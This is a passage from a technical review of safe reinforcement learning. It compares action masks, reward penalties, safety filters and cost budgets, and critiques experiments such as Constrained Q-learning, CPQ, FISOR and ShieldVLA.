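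A penalty still ranks the options when no action is safe. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes a similar result for convex optimisation. A large enough penalty on the size of the violation gives the same solution as a hard constraint whenever the constraint can be met, and allows violations only when it can't. This depends on the form of the penalty. The car with a penalty of λv² for exceeding the speed limit by v kept speeding at every λ. If the penalty were λv, its penalised reward would be v − λv, and any λ above 1 would stop it speeding.

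### Policies that keep some randomness

The equivalence is only approximate for algorithms that reward randomness. Soft actor-critic (SAC), for example, adds a bonus for the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. Its ideal policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q / α), where α is a temperature. This probability is never zero, so no finite penalty removes unsafe actions completely.

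Suppose a penalty of 10 lowers the value of the warehouse robot's loading bay from 10 to 0, while the way round has a value of 6. The robot still enters the loading bay 0.25% of the time with α = 1 and 4.7% with α = 2, whereas with a mask it never does. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that a penalty can bring the policy as close as desired to the constrained one. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the two policies also have the same most likely action in every feasible state. A designer can therefore train with randomness and deploy only the most likely actions.

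With either method, the entropy bonus also changes which safe route the agent prefers. A masked agent's entropy is at most ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in a state with four safe actions and zero in a state with one, so the agent tends to avoid states with few safe actions. On a grid with a cliff, higher temperatures moved the agent's path away from the edge. The path took longer, but random disturbances were less likely to push the agent over.

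### Learning behind a safety filter

Filtering the executed action can also lead to the same policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies a filter that leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces each unsafe action with a safe one. An action is safe if every possible next state is in the largest set of states in which the agent can stay safe forever. The agent treats the filter as part of its environment and learns the values of the actions it proposes.

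If the filter turns a proposal a into φ(s, a), the best value the agent can get by choosing a proposal is

max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of Q(s, a)

The filtered problem has the same optimal state values as the problem with unsafe actions removed, because the filter can output every safe action and no unsafe ones. At the warehouse junction, the loading bay has a value of 6 with the filter, 10 with a restricted maximum and 10 − 2λ with a penalty. When λ is above 2, the robot takes the same route under all three methods.

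The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that rewards and transitions don't change over time, that every episode starts in the safe set, and that a perfect, fixed filter exists. It then has three parts:

- The agent never leaves the safe set, even during training.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted problems also converges with the filter, provided that it still meets its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration.
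- If the learned policy is within ε of the best filtered return, then running it with the filter on gives a return within ε of the best safe policy.

As the fork example showed, the filter has to be on during training, not only afterwards.

The same proof works for a stricter filter, but the result is then the best policy within a smaller safe set, so Oh and colleagues recommend the most permissive filter available. They claim that filtering does not reduce performance relative to the best *safe* policy, but an unsafe policy may achieve a higher return.

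#### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed target while avoiding four pillars and the surrounding walls. In the Circle task, it earns rewards for driving fast along a circle inside the walls.

They first trained a safety critic and a fallback policy, and built two filters from them. The value-based filter compares the critic's estimate with a threshold. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car safely slows almost to a stop. The baselines were SAC with episodes that end at a violation, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which trains under a cost budget. They ran each method five times, for 100,000 steps per run in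 Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

The car had no violations with the rollout-based filter and some with the value-based filter, though fewer than with either baseline. Returns with both filters matched or exceeded the baselines' returns, and in Circle the rollout-based filter led to clearly higher returns than SAC. CPO learned much more slowly, but when Oh and colleagues trained it to convergence, it caught up in Goal and reached SAC's level in Circle.

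The comparison favours the filters in several ways. Training the safety policy took 2 million steps, 20 times the budget for Goal, but the violation counts cover only the later task training. Oh and colleagues chose the value-based filter's thresholds from a sweep, based on return and violations. CPO's network had 64 neurons per layer, while the others had 256. The rollout-based filter also needs a simulator at every step, so its perfect record wouldn't carry over to a car whose simulator is wrong.

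The experiments don't include a large penalty, so they don't test whether penalties and filters lead to the same policy. Ending an episode gives a violation a future value of zero, which may not be low enough to deter it. Ending episodes also leaves the return of every safe policy unchanged, so the best discounted return in SAC's version of the task can't be lower than the best with a filter. The filter therefore probably does better in Circle because it makes learning easier. Oh and colleagues suggest that it prevents unsafe exploration, which concentrates the data on productive driving.

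### When some risk is unavoidable

If every action has even a one-in-a-million chance of failure, a mask that requires certain safety rejects them all. *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty* (2022) points out that safety with probability one may be impossible under random disturbances. Oh and colleagues consider disturbances with a known maximum size. Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove their theorem only for deterministic systems, and expect penalties to harm performance when noise leaves no safe set.

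A designer can instead let the mask allow actions whose risk is below a limit, but then the mask and a penalty no longer always lead to the same policy. Suppose a robot chooses a speed once, and the limit is a 0.5% risk of failure. Driving slowly earns 1 with a risk of 0.1%, driving at medium speed earns 3 with a risk of 0.2%, and driving fast earns 25 with a risk of 1%. The mask rejects only the fast option, so the robot drives at medium speed.

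| Penalty for failure | Slow | Medium | Fast | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 25 | fast |
| 2,000 | −1 | −1 | 5 | fast |
| 4,000 | −3 | −5 | −15 | slow |

The penalised robot switches from fast to slow at a penalty of about 2,667 and never chooses medium speed, whatever the penalty. In a deterministic system, a larger penalty than necessary did no harm, but here it makes the robot minimise risk regardless of reward. The mask has the opposite flaw, because it would let the robot accept a risk of 0.49% instead of 0.1% for even the smallest gain in reward.

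### One decision under a budget

A budget on expected cost causes a similar problem. Suppose the limit is 0.5, a safe action has a reward of 4 and no cost, and a risky action has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1. An agent that takes the risky action with probability p earns 4 + 6p on average, at an expected cost of p. The best policy within the limit takes each action half the time and earns 7 on average.

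| Method | Probability of risky action | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy within the limit | 0.5 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Mask on each action's cost | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiplier below 6 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Multiplier of 6 | any | 4 to 10 | 0 to 1 |
| Multiplier above 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The mask rejects the risky action because its cost exceeds 0.5. The correct multiplier is 6, but it only makes the two actions equally good, as λ = 2 did for the warehouse robot's routes. The agent is therefore indifferent between all policies, including those that break the limit. The multiplier would also be 6 for any other limit between 0 and 1, so it doesn't indicate how often to take the risky action. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to argue that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

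Whether 7 is better than 4 depends on the purpose of the limit. In half of all runs, the mixed policy incurs a cost of 1, which is twice the limit. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) studies limits on the probability of failure and warns that the optimal controller will deliberately fail in some runs to improve its average performance. A constant penalty for unsafe states doesn't generally give the optimal policy for a problem with such a limit.

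The preferred action can change if the limit applies to each episode separately. In an example from *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020), the cost budget is 0.5 per episode, and exceeding it ends the episode without a reward. One action always has a cost of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5. The other exceeds the budget half the time, so its average reward is only 0.4. An algorithm that limits only the expected cost still chooses the second action, because its average cost is also 0.5.

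### Two decisions under a budget

With more than one decision, a mask can lose reward even compared with deterministic policies. Suppose there is no discounting and the limit is again 0.5. Action a has a reward of 5 and a cost of 0.4, and leads to a choice between b, with a reward of 5 and a cost of 0.4, and c, with a reward of 1 and no cost. The alternative to a ends the episode with a reward of 0.

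CPQ's test compares the cost still to come with the whole limit. At the second decision, b passes with a cost of 0.4, and the agent chooses it over c. This brings the total cost of action a to 0.8, so the test blocks a and the agent earns 0, even though a followed by c would earn 6 at a cost of 0.4.

The agent still exceeds the limit if the mask tests the *lowest possible* future cost. Action a passes because c could follow it, but b then passes too, and the agent takes b.

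| Method | Actions | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on the current policy's cost | end the episode | 0 | 0 |
| Gate on the lowest possible cost | a, then b | 10 | 0.8 |
| Fixed penalty between 10 and 15 per unit of cost | a, then c | 6 | 0.4 |
| Best random policy | a, then b 25% of the time | 7 | 0.5 |

Both gates treat the second decision as a new problem with a limit of 0.5, although the agent has already used 0.4. Value learning can normally split the problem this way because, by Bellman's principle, the rest of the best policy is also the best policy from whatever state it reaches. This fails under a budget. With a limit of 0.5, the best second action is b, but after action a only 0.1 is left, and the best action within that limit is c. For this reason, *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) finds the policy by linear programming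 instead of the usual backward recursion.

State-wise constraints avoid the problem because their limit is zero. Costs are never negative, so an agent that has kept to the limit has incurred no cost, and the limit is still zero at every later step.

### Haviv's example

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) examines a 1996 example by Haviv in which chance, not past spending, causes the failure. The agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average over the long run. With probability 1/2, it enters a region with no reward, where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state y and chooses between two actions. Action b earns a reward of 20 per step and leads to bad states 10% of the time. Action a earns only 10 per step but leads to them less often.

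Measured from the start, b averages 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, which is over the limit, so the agent has to choose a. But an agent that starts at y should choose b, because 10% is within the limit. The best action at y therefore depends on where the agent started.

Chong and colleagues restore a form of Bellman's principle by changing the limit at y. The new limit x satisfies 0.5 × 20% + 0.5x = 12.5%, so x is 5%. Only a meets this limit, and the policy is now optimal from both states.

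This repair is mathematically correct but has strange consequences. The agent faces a stricter limit at y because of a region it can no longer enter. An unlikely event can also make the limit far too loose. In another of their examples, a person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time on average and, without a lottery win, is broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is 1%, the limit after a win is (30% − 0.99 × 20%) / 0.01 = 1,020%, so the winner can squander everything without breaking the original 30% limit.

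Haviv proposed applying the limit to every run rather than to the average. This prevents the squandering, but no policy can satisfy such a limit in Haviv's example, because the agent ends up in the 20% region by chance half the time. Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only what the agent's decisions can affect, which allows b at y.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem for a rover with a limit of 5 on expected wheel damage. Tunnel A has a higher reward but is rocky half the time, and rocks cause damage of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. A sensor reading either raises the probability of rocks in A to 80%, for an expected damage of 8, or lowers it to 20%, for an expected damage of 2. The average is 5, which is within the limit, so the best policy enters A after either reading. Half the time,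 the rover therefore enters A when its expected damage is 8, above the limit, although a safe tunnel is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

If the rover replanned after the bad reading, it would go to B. But in the simplified version of the problem, setting out for A and then changing the plan earns less than committing to B from the start.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

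The usual repair is to make the remaining budget δ part of the state and update it after each step:

δ′ = (δ − c) / γ

Dividing the remaining budget by γ expresses it in terms of the new time step. With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 0.5, a cost of 0.4 leaves a new budget of 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11.

Ho and colleagues apply this update to expected costs and require the rover's future cost to stay within δ after every reading, so the rover has to choose B after the bad reading. They prove that this version of the problem satisfies Bellman's principle and has a deterministic optimal policy.

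Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use the remaining budget to mask actions. An action passes if its lowest possible expected future cost is at most δ. In the two-step example, action a passes and leaves a budget of 0.1. The mask then rejects b, so the agent takes c and earns 6. The lowest possible cost doesn't depend on the policy that collects the reward, so the mask and the policy can't keep changing in response to each other as they did in the lane-change example.

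In a deterministic system, this mask enforces the limit exactly. Rearranging the update gives δ = c + γδ′, and applying this repeatedly shows that the starting budget equals the discounted cost so far plus the discounted remaining budget. The remaining budget never becomes negative, so the total cost never exceeds the limit. The agent also always has an allowed action. If V is the lowest possible cost from the next state, an action passes the mask only if c + γV ≤ δ, which means V ≤ δ′, so the remaining budget covers at least one way to continue.

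When the state includes the budget, the limit becomes a state-wise constraint with a fixed safe set. The equivalence from the start of this section then applies, so under the same conditions, a large enough penalty for overspending leads to the same policy as the mask.

However, this constraint applies to every run, not just to the average over runs. The agent earns 6 in the two-step example and 4 in the one-step example, while the best randomised policies earn 7 in both. If only the average matters, the designer can recover the difference by randomising the starting budget. In the one-step example, a budget of 1 in half the runs and 0 in the others gives an average reward of 7. In the two-step example, a budget of 0.8 in a quarter of the runs and 0.4 in the rest also gives an average of 7.

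Chance makes the budget harder to track. Suppose an action costs nothing now but half the time leads to an unavoidable cost of 1. Its expected cost is 0.5, so the mask allows it when the budget is 0.5. If the agent then lands in the state where the cost is unavoidable, its budget is still 0.5, and the mask rejects every action. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different quantity in random environments. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) lets the policy choose the next budget together with each action.

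*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) tracks the actual budget and calculates the probability of overspending. At the end of an episode, this probability is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. At each earlier step, it is the average of the probabilities at the possible next states, after subtracting the step's cost from the budget. For the action in the last example, the probability is 50%, which can't be seen from the average cost of 0.5.

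The larger state also makes learning harder. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds the total cost so far to the state and keeps only the combinations of state and cost that the agent can reach without breaking the limit. If each step costs 0 or 1, an episode of 100 steps has at most 101 possible totals. If costs can be any amount and the agent chooses between two actions at each step, the number of possible totals can double every step, exceeding a million after 20 steps.

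## Experiments that compare masks with penalties

In theory, a mask and a large enough penalty often lead to the same policy. If one clearly beats the other in an experiment, the mask may have used better information about danger, or the experiment may have imposed different constraints on the two methods. Both explanations must be false for the result to show that masking makes the same problem easier to learn.

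### Tree problems

Kalweit and colleagues extended their fork example into a family of trees with 1 to 10 extra branches. The best safe path earns 2. Each extra branch adds a path that earns more but passes through an unsafe state. They compared Constrained Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning with a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. Constrained Q-learning needed 25% fewer samples to find the best safe policy with one extra branch, and up to 90% fewer with ten.

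The two methods have the same solution here, so the experiment compares only how quickly they reach it. The mask lists the unsafe actions from the start, while the penalised agent must try each one before its table records the danger. If every episode tried one unsafe action at random, trying them all would take one episode if there were only one such action and 29 on average if there were ten.

A designer could give the penalised agent the same list by setting the initial values of unsafe actions to minus infinity. Given the same data, ordinary Q-learning would then update the values of safe actions exactly as Constrained Q-learning does. The saving of up to 90% therefore measures the benefit of knowing the unsafe actions in advance.

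### Lane changes

The second experiment used a neural network to choose lanes in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Every method trained for 2.5 million gradient steps on the same 500,000 recorded steps. The reward measured how close the car was to its desired speed. Kalweit and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested it among 20 to 80 vehicles.

The mask enforced three rules: avoid dangerous lane changes, keep right, and change lanes at most twice in ten seconds. One baseline subtracted penalties from the reward instead, but the penalties covered different behaviour.

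| Rule | What the mask blocks | What the reward penalty charges for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | lane changes that a planner predicts are dangerous | nothing |
| Keep right | not moving right when both lanes are clear for 10 seconds, and needless moves left | every step outside the rightmost lane |
| Comfort | lane changes predicted to break the limit of two | every lane change |

To overtake a lorry, a car changes lanes twice and spends some time in a faster lane to the left. The mask allows this, but the agent trained with penalties is penalised for both lane changes and for every step in the faster lane. It therefore has to trade speed against penalties even when it follows the rules.

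Kalweit and colleagues call their other baseline Lagrangian, but its multiplier is fixed. When a recorded action breaks a rule, this method adds λQ² to the squared TD error. For a target y, the loss (y − Q)² + λQ² is smallest at

Q = y / (1 + λ)

so the method shrinks the values of forbidden actions towards zero. With λ = 1, a forbidden action worth 10 counts as 5. One worth −10 counts as −5, which makes it *more* attractive, much as a zeroed target would. The experiment therefore doesn't test a multiplier that responds to violations.

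To choose the penalty weights, Kalweit and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each baseline, training each for half the final number of steps. They picked the setting with the fewest violations among those where the car still changed lanes, so the choice favoured caution over speed. They also applied the planner's check when the baseline agents drove, so the agents differed only in how well they kept right and limited their lane changes, not in safety violations.

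Only the constrained Q-learning agent followed every rule at every step, and it also drove fast and varied least between runs. The penalty baselines either drove slowly or broke many rules. But the masked agent's perfect record on keeping right is partly automatic, because the mask checks that rule while the car is driving, whereas the penalised agents had to learn it.

A fairer comparison is with an agent that used all the same checks while driving but trained with an ordinary Q-learning target. This agent did not change lanes in any of the ten runs, possibly because the unmasked policy changes lanes so often that the comfort rule predicts a violation after any lane change and blocks it. The result supports masking the target, although the comfort rule's dependence on the policy may have exaggerated the difference.

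Kalweit and colleagues also trained the masked agent on about 20,000 steps from overhead recordings of German motorways. In simulated traffic with 20 to 40 vehicles, it performed as well as the agent trained in simulation. The two agents' performance differed more with 50 or more vehicles.

### CPQ's original tests

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The cost was the torque applied at the joints, and the discounted total had to stay within 30. Each dataset contained 2 million steps. Half came from a policy trained to respect the limit, and half from a policy that earned more reward but exceeded it.

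Two of the baselines, BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian, add a learned cost multiplier to offline methods that keep the actor close to the recorded actions. CPQ stayed within the cost limit and earned more reward than either. BEAR-Lagrangian has one multiplier for cost and another for distance from the data, and Xu and colleagues found that the two rose in turn and outweighed the reward. A third baseline, CBPL, diverged on all three robots.

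CPQ and the Lagrangian baselines differ in more than masking. The baselines have to imitate a dataset in which half of the steps come from an unsafe policy, so staying close to the data can conflict with the cost limit. CPQ only has to avoid unfamiliar actions, which may explain its advantage even if masking contributes nothing. Xu and colleagues also tried a Lagrangian update with CPQ's distorted cost critic, but that test doesn't settle whether masking contributes.

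To check whether CPQ was merely copying the safe policy, Xu and colleagues compared it with a baseline that imitated only the safe half of the data. They also changed the cost limit and found that CPQ adapted well. CPQ can reuse the same dataset for a new limit, but it must be retrained because the limit is part of the reward critic's target.

### CPQ on a larger benchmark

CPQ did much worse when Zheng and colleagues compared it with their own method, FISOR, in 2024. They used 26 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark for safe offline learning, with three seeds and 20 test episodes per task. The cost limit was 10 in Safety Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. The table shows average normalised reward and cost, where a cost above 1 exceeds the limit. The number of tasks in which each method stayed within the limit is in brackets.

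| Task family | CPQ: reward / cost | BCQ-Lagrangian: reward / cost | FISOR: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium, 9 tasks | 0.02 / 10.58 (2) | 0.38 / 11.38 (0) | 0.30 / 0.35 (9) |
| Bullet Safety Gym, 8 tasks | 0.32 / 5.28 (2) | 0.71 / 10.63 (0) | 0.39 / 0.10 (8) |
| MetaDrive, 9 tasks | −0.06 / 0.24 (9) | 0.59 / 7.48 (0) | 0.36 / 0.25 (9) |

CPQ stayed within the cost limit in 13 of the 26 tasks, but its normalised reward in those tasks was never above 0.08. In one car task, its cost was 40 times the limit. BCQ-Lagrangian, which uses a penalty, exceeded the limit in every task, so CPQ's poor results don't show that penalties work better than masks.

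Zheng and colleagues argue that CPQ is too conservative because it updates the reward values only from safe actions, and that its inflated costs distort the value function. This could explain the low rewards but not the high costs, which suggest that the gate also let many unsafe actions through. Costs were probably easier for the critic to learn in the torque tasks, because every recorded step contains a cost. Collisions are rarer and harder to predict.

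In MetaDrive, CPQ's rewards were between −0.04 and −0.08 in all nine tasks, whatever the dataset. A possible explanation is that the actor gets stuck proposing masked actions, which give it no gradient to learn from.

The comparison with FISOR doesn't isolate the effect of CPQ's mask either. The strict limits suit FISOR, which aims for no violations, while CPQ aims to stay within a budget. FISOR's policy is also a diffusion model, which generates an action by gradually removing noise, and FISOR picks the safest of 16 sampled actions.

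In Zheng and colleagues' ablations on the eight Bullet tasks, replacing FISOR's reachability critic with a cost critic lowered its average reward from 0.39 to −0.03 and raised its cost from 0.10 to 1.12. Both versions use a mask, so the difference comes entirely from the critic used to assess safety.

Two other ablations used six car tasks, on which the full method had an average cost of 0.53. Replacing the diffusion model with a conventional Gaussian policy raised the cost to 2.27. Dropping infeasible states from the policy's training raised it to 4.09, because the agent no longer learned how to recover. A method that masks unsafe steps therefore still needs to teach the agent what to do when no safe action is left.

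#### Combining a penalty with a mask at execution

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents QPT, which uses a penalty during training and a mask at execution. QPT trains a transformer to imitate recorded actions while favouring those with high reward values and low cost values. At execution, it masks any candidate action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit and picks the one with the highest reward value from the rest. The paper reports better results than strong baselines on 38 DSRL tasks.

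A designer can therefore change the limit without retraining. But the critics learn the values of the policy without its execution mask, so QPT may have the same mismatch as an agent that masks only at execution. The training penalty should reduce this mismatch because it leads the policy to propose fewer unsafe actions.

QPT also uses the lower of two cost estimates in its target, which Xu and colleagues avoided. Suppose an action costs 1 and each critic independently estimates 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The lower of the two then averages 0.75. Since the mask relies on these estimates, underestimating cost could let unsafe actions through.

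### Adding a penalty to a safeguard

Krasowski and colleagues compared three safeguards on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one, projection swaps it for the nearest safe one, and masking lets the agent choose only safe actions. All three used the same precomputed set of safe states. Krasowski and colleagues tested them with five learning algorithms and ten seeds each.

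No agent with a safeguard violated the constraint, as the theory guarantees. Replacement performed best on average. Penalizing the agent for proposing an unsafe action improved the average training reward with both replacement and projection, and the safeguard intervened less often. Krasowski and colleagues did not test the penalty with masking.

The average results hide large differences between algorithms. The table gives the quadrotor's test reward after training, where values closer to zero are better.

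| Algorithm | Replacement | Replacement with penalty | Projection | Projection with penalty | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.16 |

The penalty helped in four of these six comparisons and hurt slightly in the other two. Most of the differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which reach 0.16. Masking was the best choice for TD3 and the worst for PPO with continuous actions.

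The penalty had a clearer effect on how much the agent relied on the safeguard. With random replacement, PPO with continuous actions needed an intervention on 86% of steps when trained on the executed actions. Training it on its own proposals lowered this to 23%, and adding the penalty lowered it further to 10%. Action aliasing may explain this, since a penalty discourages the agent from proposing unsafe actions.

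With continuous actions, masking effectively faced a stricter constraint than replacement and projection. It rescales the agent's actions to fit a safe range that must have the same centre as the full range. If the full range is −1 to 1 and actions from −0.2 to 1 are safe, the mask allows only −0.2 to 0.2, a third of the safe actions. Replacement and projection could use all of them.

The benchmark also includes no agent with a penalty but no safeguard. It supports combining the two but doesn't show which is better alone.

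Other studies that Krasowski and colleagues review have similar confounds. In their 2022 analysis of masking in policy-gradient algorithms, Huang and Ontañón assume that the agent knows which actions are valid, an assumption that typically holds only in games and grid worlds. In that setting, a penalised agent that has to discover the rules is at the same disadvantage as in the tree problems. In a driving study by Wang, an agent with discrete masking reached its goal less often than one with continuous projection, but the masked agent had only three actions.

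### ShieldVLA

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, apply a gate to the policy update of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. Their method fine-tunes a pretrained model with PPO and trains a reachability critic Q_s alongside it. Here, a positive value means that the robot can stay safe. For each observation, the gate checks the critic's value for the policy's average action:

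- If Q_s is above a threshold δ, the policy trains only on the task reward.
- Otherwise, it trains only to increase Q_s, with a weight β on this loss.

β is a Lagrange multiplier updated from the measured cost, but it affects the loss only in the states that the gate flags. After training, the robot runs without a gate.

The critic needs a safety margin for every image. A separate vision-language model scores each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. Tayal and Nambi then calibrate the weighted total of these scores using one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

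#### Results against Lagrangian training

The main baseline, SafeVLA, trains the same models with PPO and a Lagrangian penalty on expected total cost. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without a violation, and then the average cost per episode.

| Task | No safety training | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car (Dubins-VL) | 0.08 / 45.7 | 0.22 / 2.66 | 0.32 / 1.30 |
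| Indoor robot (TurtleBot-Nav) | 0.30 / 22.2 | 0.34 / 14.6 | 0.54 / 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 0.45 / 13.2 | 0.59 / 1.82 | 0.68 / 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 0.15 / 14.1 | 0.34 / 8.98 | 0.49 / 5.50 |
| Robot arm (Franka-Reach) | 0.10 / 45.0 | 0.34 / 13.4 | 0.45 / 3.50 |

ShieldVLA had a higher success rate and a lower cost than SafeVLA in all five tasks. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but the costs in their table give 47% if each task counts equally and 55% if the costs are summed. They trained ShieldVLA with three seeds per task and compared it with single results for SafeVLA. The standard deviations of ShieldVLA's success rates were at most 0.05, smaller than its lead in every task.

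The threshold δ also affects the results. In a separate test on the simple car, a threshold of zero gave a cost of 4.24, worse than SafeVLA's 2.66. Raising the threshold to 0.05 reduced the cost to 0.82 and increased the success rate from 0.42 to 0.46.

#### Separating the gate from the critic

ShieldVLA changes the safety signal, the critic and the policy update all at once. Two ablations on the indoor robot help to separate them.

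| Method | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 0.34 | 14.6 |
| Penalty with ShieldVLA's critic | 0.33 | 7.80 |
| Gate with a collision signal only | 0.31 | 2.80 |
| Gate with image scores (ShieldVLA) | 0.54 | 6.90 |

Tayal and Nambi conclude that the improvement comes from the gate and not from the critic alone. This is true of the success rate, which rose from 0.33 to 0.54 when the gate replaced the penalty. But most of the cost reduction came from moving from SafeVLA to a penalty with the new critic, which lowered the cost by 6.8. Replacing the penalty with the gate lowered it by only another 0.9.

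The quality of the safety signal mattered as much as the gate. When the critic learned only from whether a collision had occurred, the gated robot was safer but succeeded in only 31% of episodes. In household fetching, however, the collision signal gave a higher success rate (60%) than the image scores (49%).

Tayal and Nambi explain the gate's benefit by the absence of any penalty in safe states. But the penalty in their ablation is proportional to max(0, −Q_s), which is also zero in safe states. With δ = 0, the value they report for this task, the two losses differ only in flagged states:

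| State | Loss with gate | Loss with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Q_s above zero | reward loss | reward loss |
| Q_s below zero | −βQ_s | reward loss − λQ_s |

In dangerous states, the penalised policy is still trained to earn reward, while the gated policy is trained only to recover. The ablation therefore tests whether dropping the reward loss in those states helps. It did on this task, although the two multipliers may also have settled at different values.

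#### Other problems with the explanation

ShieldVLA also kept its cost below SafeVLA's when Tayal and Nambi changed the colours and lighting. They suggest that the critic becomes more cautious in unfamiliar conditions, so the gate triggers earlier. But the gate doesn't operate after training, so this can't explain the test results, and the robustness must come from what the policy had already learned.

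The critic's printed target contains another problem. If ℓ is the safety margin, the target is

(1 − γ) · ℓ + γ · d · min( ℓ, Q_s at the next step )

where d is 0 at the end of an episode and 1 otherwise. A crash that ends the episode therefore has a target of only (1 − γ)ℓ, not the full margin ℓ that Tayal and Nambi describe. Suppose γ is 0.99, the margin at the crash is −1, and the margin at every earlier step is 0.5. The printed target is already positive two steps before the crash. With the full margin, it would stay negative for the last 109 steps. This matters for the robot arm, whose episodes end when it touches the obstacle, if the code follows the formula.

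All five tasks are simulations. Tayal and Nambi note that the critic can learn the boundary of the safe set only where the robot explores, so rare dangers are hard to learn.

### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | Better information for the mask or gate | Different constraint | Other main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Q-learning and an infinite penalty, trees | yes, a list of unsafe actions | no | none |
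| Constrained Q-learning and penalties, lane changes | yes, rule checks while driving | yes | fixed penalty weights |
| Masked and ordinary targets, lane changes | no | no | comfort rule depends on the policy |
| CPQ and Lagrangian methods | no | no | treatment of unfamiliar actions |
| ShieldVLA and SafeVLA | yes, a different safety signal | yes, worst margin instead of total cost | policy update |
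| Gate and penalty with ShieldVLA's critic | no | no | one task only |

The two cleanest tests both favour masking, but they compare different things. The lane-change test compares masking the critic's target with using an ordinary target and masking only at execution. The ShieldVLA test compares two policy losses, a gate and a penalty, that both use ShieldVLA's critic, and it leaves the reward critic unmasked.

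The other experiments in this area don't directly test masked value learning against penalties. SafeExplorer's cleaner ablation compares masking with treating recovery actions as if the main policy had chosen them, the risk-gating agent always received some penalty for cost, and the safety-filter tests in Safety Gymnasium had no agent with a large penalty. A direct test would penalise one agent exactly when the other's mask would block an action, give both agents the same checks while driving, and try a wide range of penalty weights.
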